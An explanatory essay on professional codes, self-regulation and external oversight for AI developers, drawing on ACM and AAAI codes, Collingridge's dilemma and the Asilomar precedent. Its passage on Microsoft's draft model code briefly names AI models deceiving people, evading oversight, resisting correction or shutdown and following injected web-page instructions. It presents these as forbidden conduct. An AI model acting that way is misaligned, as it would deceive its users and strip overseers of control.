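# Early professional codes of conduct and external oversight for AI developers

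## What are professional codes, self-regulation and external oversight?

Professional codes of conduct and external oversight are two ways of controlling risky work that most people cannot judge for themselves. A professional code is a set of written rules that binds members of an occupation, whoever employs them. External oversight means that a body the workers do not control checks their work. Medicine, engineering, nuclear power and finance all use both.

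AI has less of either. AI developers, the people who design, train or test AI systems, can join a professional society and accept its code, but they don't have to. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist at Boston University, told D'Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, that doctors need a licence to practise and AI researchers do not. Since the 1980s people have argued that developers should adopt a code and accept external oversight early, before the field's habits become difficult to change.

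The term "code of conduct" is confusing because companies and journalists use it for rules about engineers, terms that customers must accept and, lately, rules about how an AI model behaves. It helps to ask who writes the rules under any arrangement, whom they bind, who checks compliance and what happens to someone who breaks them.

### Who writes the rules, and whom they bind

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Whom they bind | Who checks | Heaviest usual penalty |
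|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's managers | The company's own staff | The same managers, or a committee they appoint | Dismissal for a person; nothing fixed for the company |
| Professional code | A professional society | Its members, whoever employs them | The society's ethics committee, usually after a complaint | Expulsion from the society |
| Oath | Whoever drafts the promise | The person who makes it in public | Usually nobody | Loss of reputation, unless a sanction comes with the oath |
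| Licensing | A legislature, usually with a licensing board | Everyone who does the reserved work | The board | Loss of the legal right to do the work |
| Self-regulation | An occupation or industry | Those who join | A body that the members run | Expulsion, or fines the members have agreed to |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, with a government agency's approval | Everyone in the business, since membership is compulsory | The body, with the agency above it | Exclusion from the business |
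| External oversight | A legislature, an agency or whoever commissions the overseer | Usually companies | A body the developer does not control | Anything from a bad report to a ban on release |

The rows overlap in practice. A doctor typically holds a licence, answers to a professional code, works under a hospital's policies and may have sworn an oath as a student. A professional code is also a form of self-regulation, since members of the occupation write it and enforce it on one another.

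A 2016 guide to professional ethics from the University of Oxford points out that in some professions, a person who loses membership in a professional society can no longer practise. This happens where the law reserves the work for members. Elsewhere, an expelled member loses a credential but can keep doing the same job.

The Oxford guide explains professional codes as a response to unequal power. Professionals have expertise and resources that their clients and the public lack, so they promise competence, honesty and care in return for trust. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, introducing an earlier version of a code for computing professionals, gave a less flattering history. They wrote that associations have used codes to establish that they are professions, or to regulate members and so convince the public that they deserve to regulate themselves. Both accounts are probably right. The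 Oxford guide also warns that a code which raises a profession's standing can lapse into "window dressing".

Company policies resemble professional codes, but the managers who write them can also change them, even when the rules are detailed and strict. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, for example, describes an internal Responsible AI Standard, which the company rebuilt this year, and reviews of products before release. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to keep, and it has the same weakness.

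External oversight covers the widest range, from mild forms such as third-party audits to government agencies that can enter the building and halt the work. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation examines a company's claims or systems, often because the company invited it. Supervised self-regulation is close to the strict end of the range. The standard example is FINRA, which polices American brokers under a federal agency.

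Some of these arrangements bind people and others bind companies, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for the other. The argument for binding individual developers is that they see the danger first, understand it, and may need more than their own opinion to challenge a manager's. Companies, however, decide what to release, which is one reason to bind them directly. Another is that they face a collective-action problem that a personal code does nothing to solve, since all of them might gain from restraint but each loses customers if it acts alone. Still, a rule for companies gives little help to an engineer whose employer ignores it.

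Public pledges tend to blur the line between professional codes and company self-regulation, because both individuals and companies can sign them. D'Agostino reports that by June 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had collected signatures for its pledge on lethal autonomous weapons from 274 companies and organisations and 3,806 individuals. An individual can keep such a pledge by declining an assignment, while a company keeps it by turning down a contract, which its shareholders may object to.

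### A failed test, a week before release

Suppose a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable models, plans to release a new model next Monday. An engineer tests it for dangerous biological knowledge with a few hundred questions about growing and spreading pathogens. The company decided months ago that a model giving useful answers to more than a fifth of them needs extra safeguards before anyone outside the company can use it. This model gives useful answers to a third, and the safeguards do not exist yet. Her manager thinks the test is too strict and wants to keep the release date.

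Under company policy alone, she must follow the policy, which probably requires her to record the result and send it to an internal safety committee. The committee or the chief executive can stop the release. They can also grant an exception or raise the limit by Thursday without telling anyone outside the company. The company can dismiss her if she hides the result. If it overrides its own limit, it has broken only its own rule, although a consumer regulator might look into it if the company had advertised that limit.

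A professional code adds a duty that her manager cannot waive. A typical code requires her to report the danger inside the company, and if its leaders do nothing, she may have to report it outside. She may also refuse to work on the release. The society behind the code has no authority over the model. It can hear a complaint against her for keeping quiet, or against her manager for burying the result if the manager is a member, but any hearing would come well after Monday.

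If she had sworn an oath to put public safety before her employer's interests, she would have a strong personal reason to speak up and some words to use when she did. But she would have no one to report her concerns to, and the executives would still decide whether the release went ahead.

Licensing helps only if the law reserves the right step for licence-holders. If a licensed engineer has to sign the safety assessment before any release, she can refuse, and the company cannot lawfully go ahead until another licence-holder signs. That colleague would risk losing their livelihood if her refusal proved justified. If the law required a licence only for training models, she could not block a release in this way, though the licensing board could still punish her for misconduct.

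Now suppose the leading companies have set up an association and agreed that no member will release a model that fails the test. This is industry self-regulation. She reports the result to the colleague who deals with the association, and the company must pass it on. The association can demand a delay, and it can fine the company if its members have given it that power. The company can respond by resigning, and a rival that never joined can release a similar model the same week.

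Under supervised self-regulation, a company can't avoid the rules by resigning from the industry body, because it must be a member to stay in business. A government agency has also approved the rule about the test. The engineer's duty is much the same as before, but the industry body can now order the company to wait. If the body's officials are too lenient with a large member, the agency can overrule them.

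Under external oversight, her duty depends on the law or contract that set up the overseer. It may require the company to file every test result, or give her a protected right to contact the overseer herself. To stop the release, an overseer needs both the power to block it and a way to learn about the failed test. An auditor with full access to the test records but no powers can document the failure, but the company can still release the model. An agency that can block a release but can't see the records will let the model through unless she, or someone like her, reports the test.

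A code or an oath can get the engineer to speak up, which may be enough if her executives are open to persuasion or afraid of publicity. Stopping a chief executive who is neither requires legal force, through a signature the company must obtain, an industry body it cannot leave, or an agency that can refuse permission.

### The codes that already cover AI developers

AI developers who want a professional code do not have to wait for one. At least four societies offer codes that cover their work.

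The oldest of the computing codes comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals founded in 1947. Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession* traces it to guidelines from 1966 and a first code from 1972. ACM revised the code substantially two decades later and again in 2018, after a two-year consultation. The revised code (ACM, 2018) has four parts: general ethical principles, professional responsibilities, principles for leaders, and compliance. Members' commitments include contributing to human well-being, avoiding harm and being honest.

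The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, adapted this text and adopted the result in January 2019. The adaptation was light. Where ACM opens with the statement that computing professionals' actions change the world, AAAI inserts a mention of AI professionals in particular. The substance bears directly on the engineer and her failed test:

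- She has an obligation to report any signs of risk that might result in harm. If leaders do not act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but she should first assess the situation carefully, because misguided reports can do harm too.
- She should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce risks in machine learning systems, and must report anything that might result in major risk to "appropriate parties".
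- If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess it often as its use evolves, or not deploy it.
- She must follow her employer's rules unless she has a compelling ethical reason not to, and must then accept responsibility for breaking them.
- She should keep trade secrets, except where they are evidence that someone has violated the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. Even then she may disclose them only to appropriate authorities.

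Applied to the invented case, the code is more demanding than its reputation for vagueness suggests. A manager who buried the result would arguably be violating the code, and that would release the engineer from confidentiality. But the code leaves the hard decisions to her, because it has no list of "appropriate parties" and no test for when whistleblowing becomes required rather than possible. AAAI acknowledges this in the preamble, which describes the code as a basis for ethical decisions and "not an algorithm".

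Managers have heavier duties. AAAI expects leaders to set policies consistent with the code and to act when someone violates them. It also considers it unacceptable in itself to design a process that tends to enable violations. A chief executive who belonged to AAAI could face a complaint on that ground.

The other two codes come from broader engineering and IT bodies. The IEEE, the international institute of electrical and electronics engineers, had more than 400,000 members in 2016, according to the University of Oxford. Its code, last revised in 2020, is a list of ten short commitments. Members agree to put the public's safety, health and welfare first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment. They also agree not to retaliate against people who report a violation, a commitment aimed more at engineers' managers than at the engineers themselves.

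BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT (formerly the British Computer Society), groups its rules under the public interest, competence and integrity, duty to the "relevant authority" (usually an employer or client), and duty to the profession. Members must have due regard for public health, security and the well-being of others, but they may disclose confidential information only with the relevant authority's permission or where legislation requires it. That exception is narrower than AAAI's, so an engineer who belonged to both societies could be forbidden by the BCS code to disclose something that AAAI's code permits.

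All four societies can discipline only their own members. ACM's procedure covers its members and those of its special interest groups. A complainant must identify the provision allegedly violated, and ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics decides the case. A sanctioned person has 30 days to appeal both the finding and the penalty to a separate ACM committee. ACM discloses little of this process, and an article in Communications of the ACM, the society's own magazine, records an argument that it should disclose more about the violations it finds.

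The heaviest penalty these societies can impose is loss of membership. Gotterbarn, who chaired the task force behind ACM's 2018 code, describes a case in which repeated violations end in "membership revocation and ban". AAAI's Executive Council can suspend or expel a member, and the IEEE can censure, suspend or expel one. A member expelled from BCS also loses the chartered title it awards, which some British employers value.

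None of these bodies can stop a person from building AI systems, fine a company or delay a release. Expulsion might seriously harm an academic who depends on a society's conferences and journals, but it would hardly affect an engineer at a company that publishes little. Many developers are also beyond these bodies' reach. The Oxford guide observed in 2016 that AI research may be done by people with no links to an accredited professional body.

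### Microsoft's code for models

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as a set of behavioural limits for the company's in-house models. Despite its name, it does not bind any professionals. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the document is 37 pages long.

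Some limits are red lines that neither users nor the businesses deploying a model can override. Models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, evade human oversight, or resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. Other rules set a chain of command, in which the code outranks a user's preferences and any instructions found on a web page. A model must keep its reasoning visible and stay within the task its operator set. Any AI system it delegates work to must follow limits at least as strict. Gibson reports that Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on the draft and intends a revised version to guide model development from 2027.

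Such a document exists in AI, and has no obvious counterpart in medicine, because developers cannot fully predict what an AI system will do. The Oxford guide explains that professional codes cover how professionals behave and what their products do, on the assumption that the professional controls the product. Since AI developers lack full control, the system's behaviour also becomes a subject for rules.

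By the four questions in the table, though, the draft is company policy, because Microsoft writes it, checks it and can change it. It is a product specification, much as the separate "code of conduct" for Microsoft's AI services is a contract with customers. Nobody can expel a model from a profession or take away its livelihood. If the model in the invented case were Microsoft's, its answers about pathogens could well cross a red line, and the remedy would be to retrain or withhold it. The rules Gibson lists neither require the engineer to report the result nor protect her if she does.

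## Why adopt codes and a watchdog while the field is young?

The campaign for professional conduct in AI grew out of an argument about weapons. Computing already had some written guidelines from the ACM, but *The history of digital ethics* (2025) describes a common view among practitioners that they didn't need ethics because their technology was neutral and their aims were good. Military funding made that view harder to hold. According to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*, computer scientists at Stanford and at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto formed an online discussion group in October 1981 and founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) the next year.

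CPSR opposed two American programmes. The Strategic Computing Initiative funded military AI, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan announced in 1983, aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. Finn and DuPont (2020) recount in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* that the group's early arguments were mostly technical. It argued that nobody should build the software because it would probably contain errors. CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members had opposed nuclear war as doctors.

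In Britain, BCS held a meeting in December 1985 on the professional questions raised by work for SDI. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden chaired it, and the speakers included the philosopher Bernard Williams and Richard Ennals. Ennals recalled in *Book Reviews* (1989) that SDI had split British AI researchers into two camps. For some, professional ethics was a smokescreen that spared them from judging their own actions. Others believed that professionals had duties beyond those of ordinary citizens.

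In *Raising the Standard of AI Products*, Bundy and Clutterbuck (1985) suggested an association of AI companies that would regulate its members through a code of practice and precedents from earlier cases. Membership would give customers some assurance of quality.

In *Professionalism and AI*, Blay Whitby (1988) wrote that "the time has come" for everyone working in AI to take professionalism seriously. He expected pressure from several directions to produce codes, and thought they would be largely worthless unless people at the "sharp end" of AI wrote them. His book of the same year, *Artificial Intelligence: A Handbook of Professionalism*, set out questions for a worried AI professional to consider. Ennals admired its calm but complained that it worked through few hard cases. He also thought dissenters needed a practical alternative to the work they objected to, which Whitby did not attempt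 to provide.

Paula Boddington, a philosopher at Oxford, returned to the subject with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. In *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), she studied other professions in search of workable codes, but she was more doubtful than Whitby that their models would fit.

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, told an interviewer from the university's AI institute that AI science was like a "late-stage teenager" with extraordinary new powers and an unfinished frontal cortex (Stanford HAI, *Rob Reich*, 2022). He said almost nobody could name an AI scientist who had lost their place in respectable research because of their model. Biologists, by contrast, had agreed a moratorium on editing human embryos with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and had ostracised a researcher who broke it, he said.

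Reich wanted the most prominent AI scientists to speak up for a shared code of conduct. He also wanted auditing agencies and civil society groups to hold companies to account, and existing regulators to do more. For instance, the US agency that enforces job discrimination law could examine AI hiring tools.

### The argument, premise by premise

None of these writers sets the case out formally, but between them they rely on five premises:

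1. Developers can foresee serious harms.
2. Norms are easier to set while a field is small and few interests depend on its current habits.
3. Law arrives late.
4. A field that waits will write its rules after a scandal.
5. One company's policies do not bind its rivals.

The argument is that AI developers should adopt a common code and accept outside checks now. Its premises vary in strength, and some are better reasons for a watchdog than for a code.

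Early writers predicted the kinds of trouble AI would cause quite well. In his 1989 review, Ennals listed cases that a future handbook should work through, all of which would still be relevant today. They included blame for defective medical systems, automation that deskills workers, companies that disable a system's explanations to make more money, and dependence on another country's hardware.

Predicting how a harm will come about is much harder. In *AI, Ethics, and Professionalism*, a talk to BCS in October 2019, Whitby used the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to sort applicants' CVs. By 2015 it was clearly biased against women, and in 2017 Amazon gave up because it could not fix the problem. Nobody had programmed the tool to prefer men. Whitby's best guess was that it had learned to do so from ten years of data on successful applicants. An author in 1989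 could have written a rule against discrimination by computer, but would have struggled to write a test that would detect this tool's bias. Foreseeing a kind of harm can support a general duty to look for harm and report it, but it helps much less with technical standards.

**Setting norms in a small field.** The best evidence for this premise comes from *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016), which reviews several decades of risk regulation. The apparent successes included the management of some risks from scientific research itself, including early genetic engineering. Experts knew little about those risks, but the researchers formed a small, closely connected group that could argue about them in detail, and public funders could attach conditions to their grants. Parson admits that the good outcomes may have been luck.

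The SDI dispute is less encouraging. AI was a small field in 1985, but it already had a powerful customer in the military. Finn and DuPont write that military funding dominated American computer science at the time and that a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth. Researchers at Xerox could speak up fairly safely because their managers tolerated it, but activists who worked on defence contracts could lose their security clearances. Independence from military funding probably mattered more than the size of the field.

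A young field may also have nobody to enforce its norms. Boddington's chapter *Codes of Professional Ethics* (2017) argues that a code is only as good as the institution behind it. Ennals wondered in 1989 whether AI was a coherent profession or a "chance collection of individuals" who shared a technology.

In the study of regulation, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the "pacing problem" as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Legislators have to learn about a product, agree on what to call it and assemble a majority, and by then the product may have changed. *The Moral Check* (2026) depicts frontier AI as accelerating exponentially while institutional oversight advances linearly. The comparison is illustrative rather than measured, but few people in this debate dispute that oversight lags.

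The dispute is over how much the lag matters. Parson observes that regulation of well-understood risks usually catches up. Countries had millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. He counts this as a success only where the delay doesn't cause sudden or irreversible damage. The same condition seems to apply to AI. A law on biased hiring tools still does some good if it comes five years late, but a law on models that help people spread pathogens may not. Reich concluded that professional norms have to fill the gap, which assumes that a profession can revise its norms faster than a legislature can pass a law.

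Reich told Stanford HAI that it often takes an outrage to move a profession or its regulators. He cited Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. BCS similarly cited the Horizon scandal when it called for professional registration in *AI brings new ethical challenges and the need for professional registration*. In that scandal, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software.

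Rules written after a scandal can also be bad. Boddington's example is thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The reaction to those defects made research on pregnant women harder and kept the drug from patients who had little or no chance of becoming pregnant.

Codes can also be written before a scandal occurs. The EPSRC, a British research funder, helped produce principles for robotics, which Boddington reads as an attempt to avoid the kind of public backlash that genetically modified crops had met. But an early code does not guarantee good conduct. In 1931 Germany's interior minister issued guidelines on medical experiments that required informed consent and prohibited experiments on the dying. Boddington calls them impressive for their time, yet within a few years doctors who knew about them were taking part in Nazi atrocities. This case challenges the view that the main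 task is to get a good text written early.

Reich is surely right that a corporate code does nothing about bad practice at other companies. He said that a "gold star" on one company leaves society no better off. But a professional code doesn't bind rival companies either, and Bundy and Clutterbuck's association would have bound only those that chose to join. His point therefore mainly supports outside checks that apply to every company, which explains why he did not ask for professional norms alone.

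### The Collingridge dilemma

The premise about foresight is in tension with the premise about small fields, and the best-known account of that tension predates all these calls. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that to control a technology, people have to know that it does harm and be able to change it, and that they rarely have both the knowledge and the ability at once. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a line quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

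Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now everyone can see the problems, but change is difficult because technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others.

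The dilemma is as good a reason to wait as to act early, though people often cite it as a reason to act early. It supports the premise that norms are easier to set in a young field, but undermines the premise that developers can foresee the harms. Current writing about AI still presents both sides. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes early action as easy but uncertain, and delay as clearer but more costly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". As *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) summarises it, acting too early may entrench weak measures, while waiting for better evidence may leave societies exposed to harm.

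Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge did not consider control hopeless, and he advised accepting ignorance about the future and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which he called "corrigible". A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it before it does much damage. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment and reducing the dogmatism of experts.

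Croy identifies a problem with this advice. Corrigibility costs money, because someone has to monitor for errors and pay to fix them. If nobody in 1908 could predict air pollution, nobody could work out what monitoring it would cost or whether it was worth the expense. And if ignorance were total, there would be no reason to prefer one path over another. Croy's solution is that knowledge comes by degrees, and what we know about most technologies falls between total ignorance and complete knowledge. Where little is known, developers should pursue a variety of paths and ensure that some are easy to reverse.

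Parson's cases support this moderate reading. He found that the tension between knowledge and control was real but often manageable. It eased when a new technology did harm through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants. It also eased in nuclear power and aviation, where a limited number of competent operators could build in several layers of safety. The hard cases involved newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depended on how people reacted to a technology, and technologies, such as AI, that Parson considered too loosely defined to regulate as one thing.

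That was a fair description of "AI" as a whole in 2016, and still is, but some parts of it are easier. A frontier model that gives useful answers about growing pathogens poses a fairly specific danger, and only a few companies can build the most capable models. It is much harder to predict how millions of people will change their behaviour around AI systems. On Parson's evidence, early rules should have a better chance of addressing the pathogen danger than AI's effects on society at large.

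### The case for waiting

Opponents of early codes can argue that developers have limited control over their systems. In Boddington's own account, a code presupposes that a profession's knowledge roughly keeps up with its work. Boddington told Davey (2017), in *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*, that a structural engineer cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't know the building would fall down. She has to be able to work that out, but an AI developer may honestly be unable to do the same for a system. If nobody yet knows what good practice is, a code that demands it will be either vague or wrong.

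An early code that is wrong may stay wrong for a long time. Boddington's article *Rocky ethical territory to traverse to reach AI code* (2017) cites social science, which borrowed its ethics rules from medical research, where the risks were quite different. She thinks the borrowed rules hampered a lot of valid work. She also warns that ill-judged restrictions on AI could hamper people who are trying to combat bad actors. An article in City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor on the same problem in legislation. He writes that technical definitions expire and that regulatory text ages faster than the technology it covers.

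Early rules may also favour established companies, which can spare staff for drafting committees and tend to regard their own methods as the sensible standard. They can also afford compliance costs that a new company can't. The City Journal article raises the concern of regulatory capture by "the loudest voices with the deepest pockets", in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. Whitby's insistence that the people who do the work write the code makes this concern more serious, since those who understand the work best usually have the most to gain from lenient rules.

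A code can do damage even if its content is sound. Boddington's chapter has a section on how codes make matters worse. Staff may decide that ethics is somebody else's job, or do only what the code requires. People who sign an easy declaration may end up thinking too highly of their own character.

The City Journal article also draws on history, counting 50 years from Edison's first power station to the Federal Power Commission and 50 from the Wright brothers to the Federal Aviation Administration. It suggests that AI began in either 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton published an influential paper on machine learning, or 1993, when Nvidia was founded. If AI began in 1993, the article says, the industry has a little time left before Congress creates a new agency.

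This is the weakest part of the case. The founding of a famous agency is a poor marker for the start of regulation. Congress gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots and certify aircraft in 1926, only 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Even a long delay would not show that waiting was wise. The article also urges AI companies to organise their own regulation quickly, before politicians do it for them, so it does not really recommend waiting. It differs from Reich on who should write and enforce the early rules.

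### Provisional rules and duties of process

The usual reply to the concern that early standards will become locked in is to make the rules easy to change. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating rules as provisional, judging them by their results, and giving institutions the authority to adapt them. Parson wants regulators to be able to tighten or loosen controls as they learn, with more of the decisions delegated to technical experts. He acknowledges that this delegation would reduce democratic control over those decisions.

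A professional code should suit a young field because a society can amend it without waiting for a legislature. But societies can be slow too. ACM went about 25 years without a major revision of its code before 2018, and the web and the smartphone both arrived in that time. A code meant to be provisional probably needs a fixed date for its next review.

Another reply is that codes can set duties about process. A developer can test a model before release, keep the results, disclose what remains uncertain and let someone else check, all without knowing what a perfectly safe model looks like. Boddington suggested something like this to Davey. Developers who can't guarantee control can at least tell people how much they know, how much they don't and what the risks are. The engineer in the earlier example of the failed pathogen test could fulfil all these duties without a settled science of biological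 risk.

Most of Reich's proposals are of this type. He recommended algorithmic impact statements, modelled on the environmental reviews that precede large building projects. He also described a Stanford scheme in which researchers seeking certain AI grants must first pass an ethics and society review.

Parson is scathing about the environmental model. In his account, formal impact assessments have rarely informed decisions about risk as their designers hoped, and many have become mere paperwork, which is close to the box-ticking Boddington describes. A duty to test and report is likely to become paperwork too if nobody has the power to act on a bad result. The process reply therefore works better for a code with a watchdog than for a code alone.

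The objection about incumbents is harder to answer. Recording test results honestly costs a small company little, but a compulsory outside audit could be very expensive. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but the few companies that build those models would then be the obvious experts to consult on the rules.

### Is AI still young?

In 1988, Whitby said the time had come to adopt codes and a watchdog. He returned to the subject in a follow-up paper, *Ethical AI* (1991), and his 2019 slides for BCS contain the line "The time to do this is now". The same advice 31 years apart should make people suspicious of the argument's urgency, and it means the argument can't be used to decide when to act. If the window for setting norms was about to close in 1988, it should have been shut by 2019, and if it was still open in 2019, there was no great hurry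 in 1988.

The situation had changed between Whitby's two statements. He had predicted that pressure would produce codes, and it did. AAAI adopted its code nine months before his talk. By then, he was complaining that AI had seen little adoption of *enforced* ethical standards, "though there has been plenty of talk". He wanted light-touch, international regulation.

Because of the delay, the field lost the chance to build up institutional experience. A body founded in 1988 along the lines that Bundy and Clutterbuck proposed would have had three decades of cases and precedents by the time Amazon abandoned its recruitment tool. A detailed technical code from 1988 would probably have been of little use by 2019, because it would have been written for the expert systems of the day, which reason from rules entered by people, while tools like Amazon's learn from data.

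It might also have drifted from its original purpose, as CPSR did. CPSR was founded early and had branches in at least 30 countries at its height. Finn and DuPont trace how the group moved from trying to limit military computing to advocating the growth of information technology, as the Cold War ended and its members and funders changed. It dissolved in 2013, before the AI systems that now cause the most concern appeared.

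Whether AI counts as young in 2026 depends on what we measure. Croy noticed that Collingridge never gave a test for when a technology is new. Croy asked whether an electric car was new in 1990, given that its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Age in years is a poor measure for AI too. Reich dated computer science to the 1950s and 1960s, but thought its graduates became socially powerful only in the 2000s.

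Collingridge's two conditions are more useful. The first is how much people know about the harms, and the second is how hard it has become to change course. People know far more about AI's harms than they did in 1988, although the newest systems keep adding new ones. The difficulty of changing course varies a lot within the field. Data centres are expensive, long-lived and already the subject of political fights. Public agencies are under pressure to build AI into inspections, fraud detection and other services, and will find it harder to remove with each year of use. But a company that wants to or has to can change within weeks how it tests a model, who sees the results and who may delay a release.

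The premise that AI is a small field with few fixed interests is no longer true, and given the military's role, it may not have been true in 1985. Methods of testing and releasing frontier models are still new enough to change without much disruption. But the companies that would have to change them now have a great deal of money at stake, and a code written by their employees would need more outside support than Whitby had in mind in 1988.

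## What did biologists achieve by regulating themselves early?

Reich used biology as his example of a field that disciplines its own members, and it is also the precedent people cite most often for AI. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of their most promising experiments, and they did. The following February they met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on safety rules that the US government soon adopted. No law required them to stop the experiments, meet or agree on rules. AI researchers followed the same method at the same venue in 2017.

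### From one experiment to a moratorium

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Biologists call DNA joined from different organisms recombinant DNA. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Mertz described her plan at a summer course in 1971 and alarmed her instructor, Robert Pollack. Pollack feared that a cancer-causing gene might spread through the human population and urged Berg to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter.

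Others carried on with material that looked safer. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) got bacteria to copy recombinant DNA, using a method simple enough for many laboratories to repeat. Scientists at a conference that June wrote to the National Academy of Sciences about the risks, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

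In July 1974 the committee published a letter calling for a voluntary pause on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new forms of antibiotic resistance, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. The committee also asked for an international meeting and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds most American biomedical research.

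The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. Cook-Deegan wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, that he knew of no violations. The sacrifice was modest because the pause covered a narrow set of experiments and lasted about seven months. Still, some researchers put important work on hold even though their rivals might have cheated.

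### Who came to Asilomar

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Cook-Deegan reports that Berg's committee invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Most were molecular biologists. A few lawyers also attended, as did 16 journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The field's critics were mostly absent from the meeting. Yi describes how the organisers considered but did not invite Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who offered to talk about eugenics and about who controls research. Signer was involved with Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that its Boston chapter had no representative at the meeting and wrote an open letter insisting that the public take part in the decisions.

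David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) notes that one working group warned about weapons anyway and recommended a ban by treaty. There was some reason to leave that subject to governments, since the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month after the conference, as *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes. But that treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme in breach of it.

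The discussion also largely left out money. Cohen and Boyer had signed the July letter, and in November Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Yi writes that Berg knew about the application but most of the people at Asilomar did not. When a colleague asked Cohen about it there, Cohen refused to discuss it. He had told Stanford's patent attorney that the money would go to the university, not to him.

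The participants agreed that research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The vote was not unanimous, and Grace lists Cohen, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg among those who opposed the organisers' document.

### Rules with grants attached

On the day the conference ended, NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules. NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976.

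The guidelines relied on two kinds of containment and required more of both for riskier experiments. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria. At its middle level, on average only one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory.

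The National Library of Medicine calls this self-regulation and credits scientists' sense of professional obligation. It also mentions that NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw the money. So the rules came mostly from scientists, but a government agency had the power to enforce them. No funder has that power over AI developers, because the leading companies pay for their own research.

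Private companies were outside the rules for the same reason. By Cook-Deegan's count, members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate recombinant DNA from 1977 onwards, but none became law. Grace found that companies generally followed the guidelines anyway. Companies could also design their work to fall outside the guidelines. Yi describes how Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, avoided the restrictions on natural animal genes by having chemists build an insulin gene from scratch. This was legitimate, and it probably avoided the feared hazard too.

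NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, as evidence accumulated that the dangers were small. According to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research by 2015.

### Cambridge holds its own review

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, did not leave the matter to NIH. In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. It had advertised a public meeting about the construction in a local newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and in June a Boston weekly put the dispute on its cover.

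The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, liked fighting with Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called public hearings, and the city council then imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work in Cambridge and appointed a review board of residents. Scheffler reports that the board included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor.

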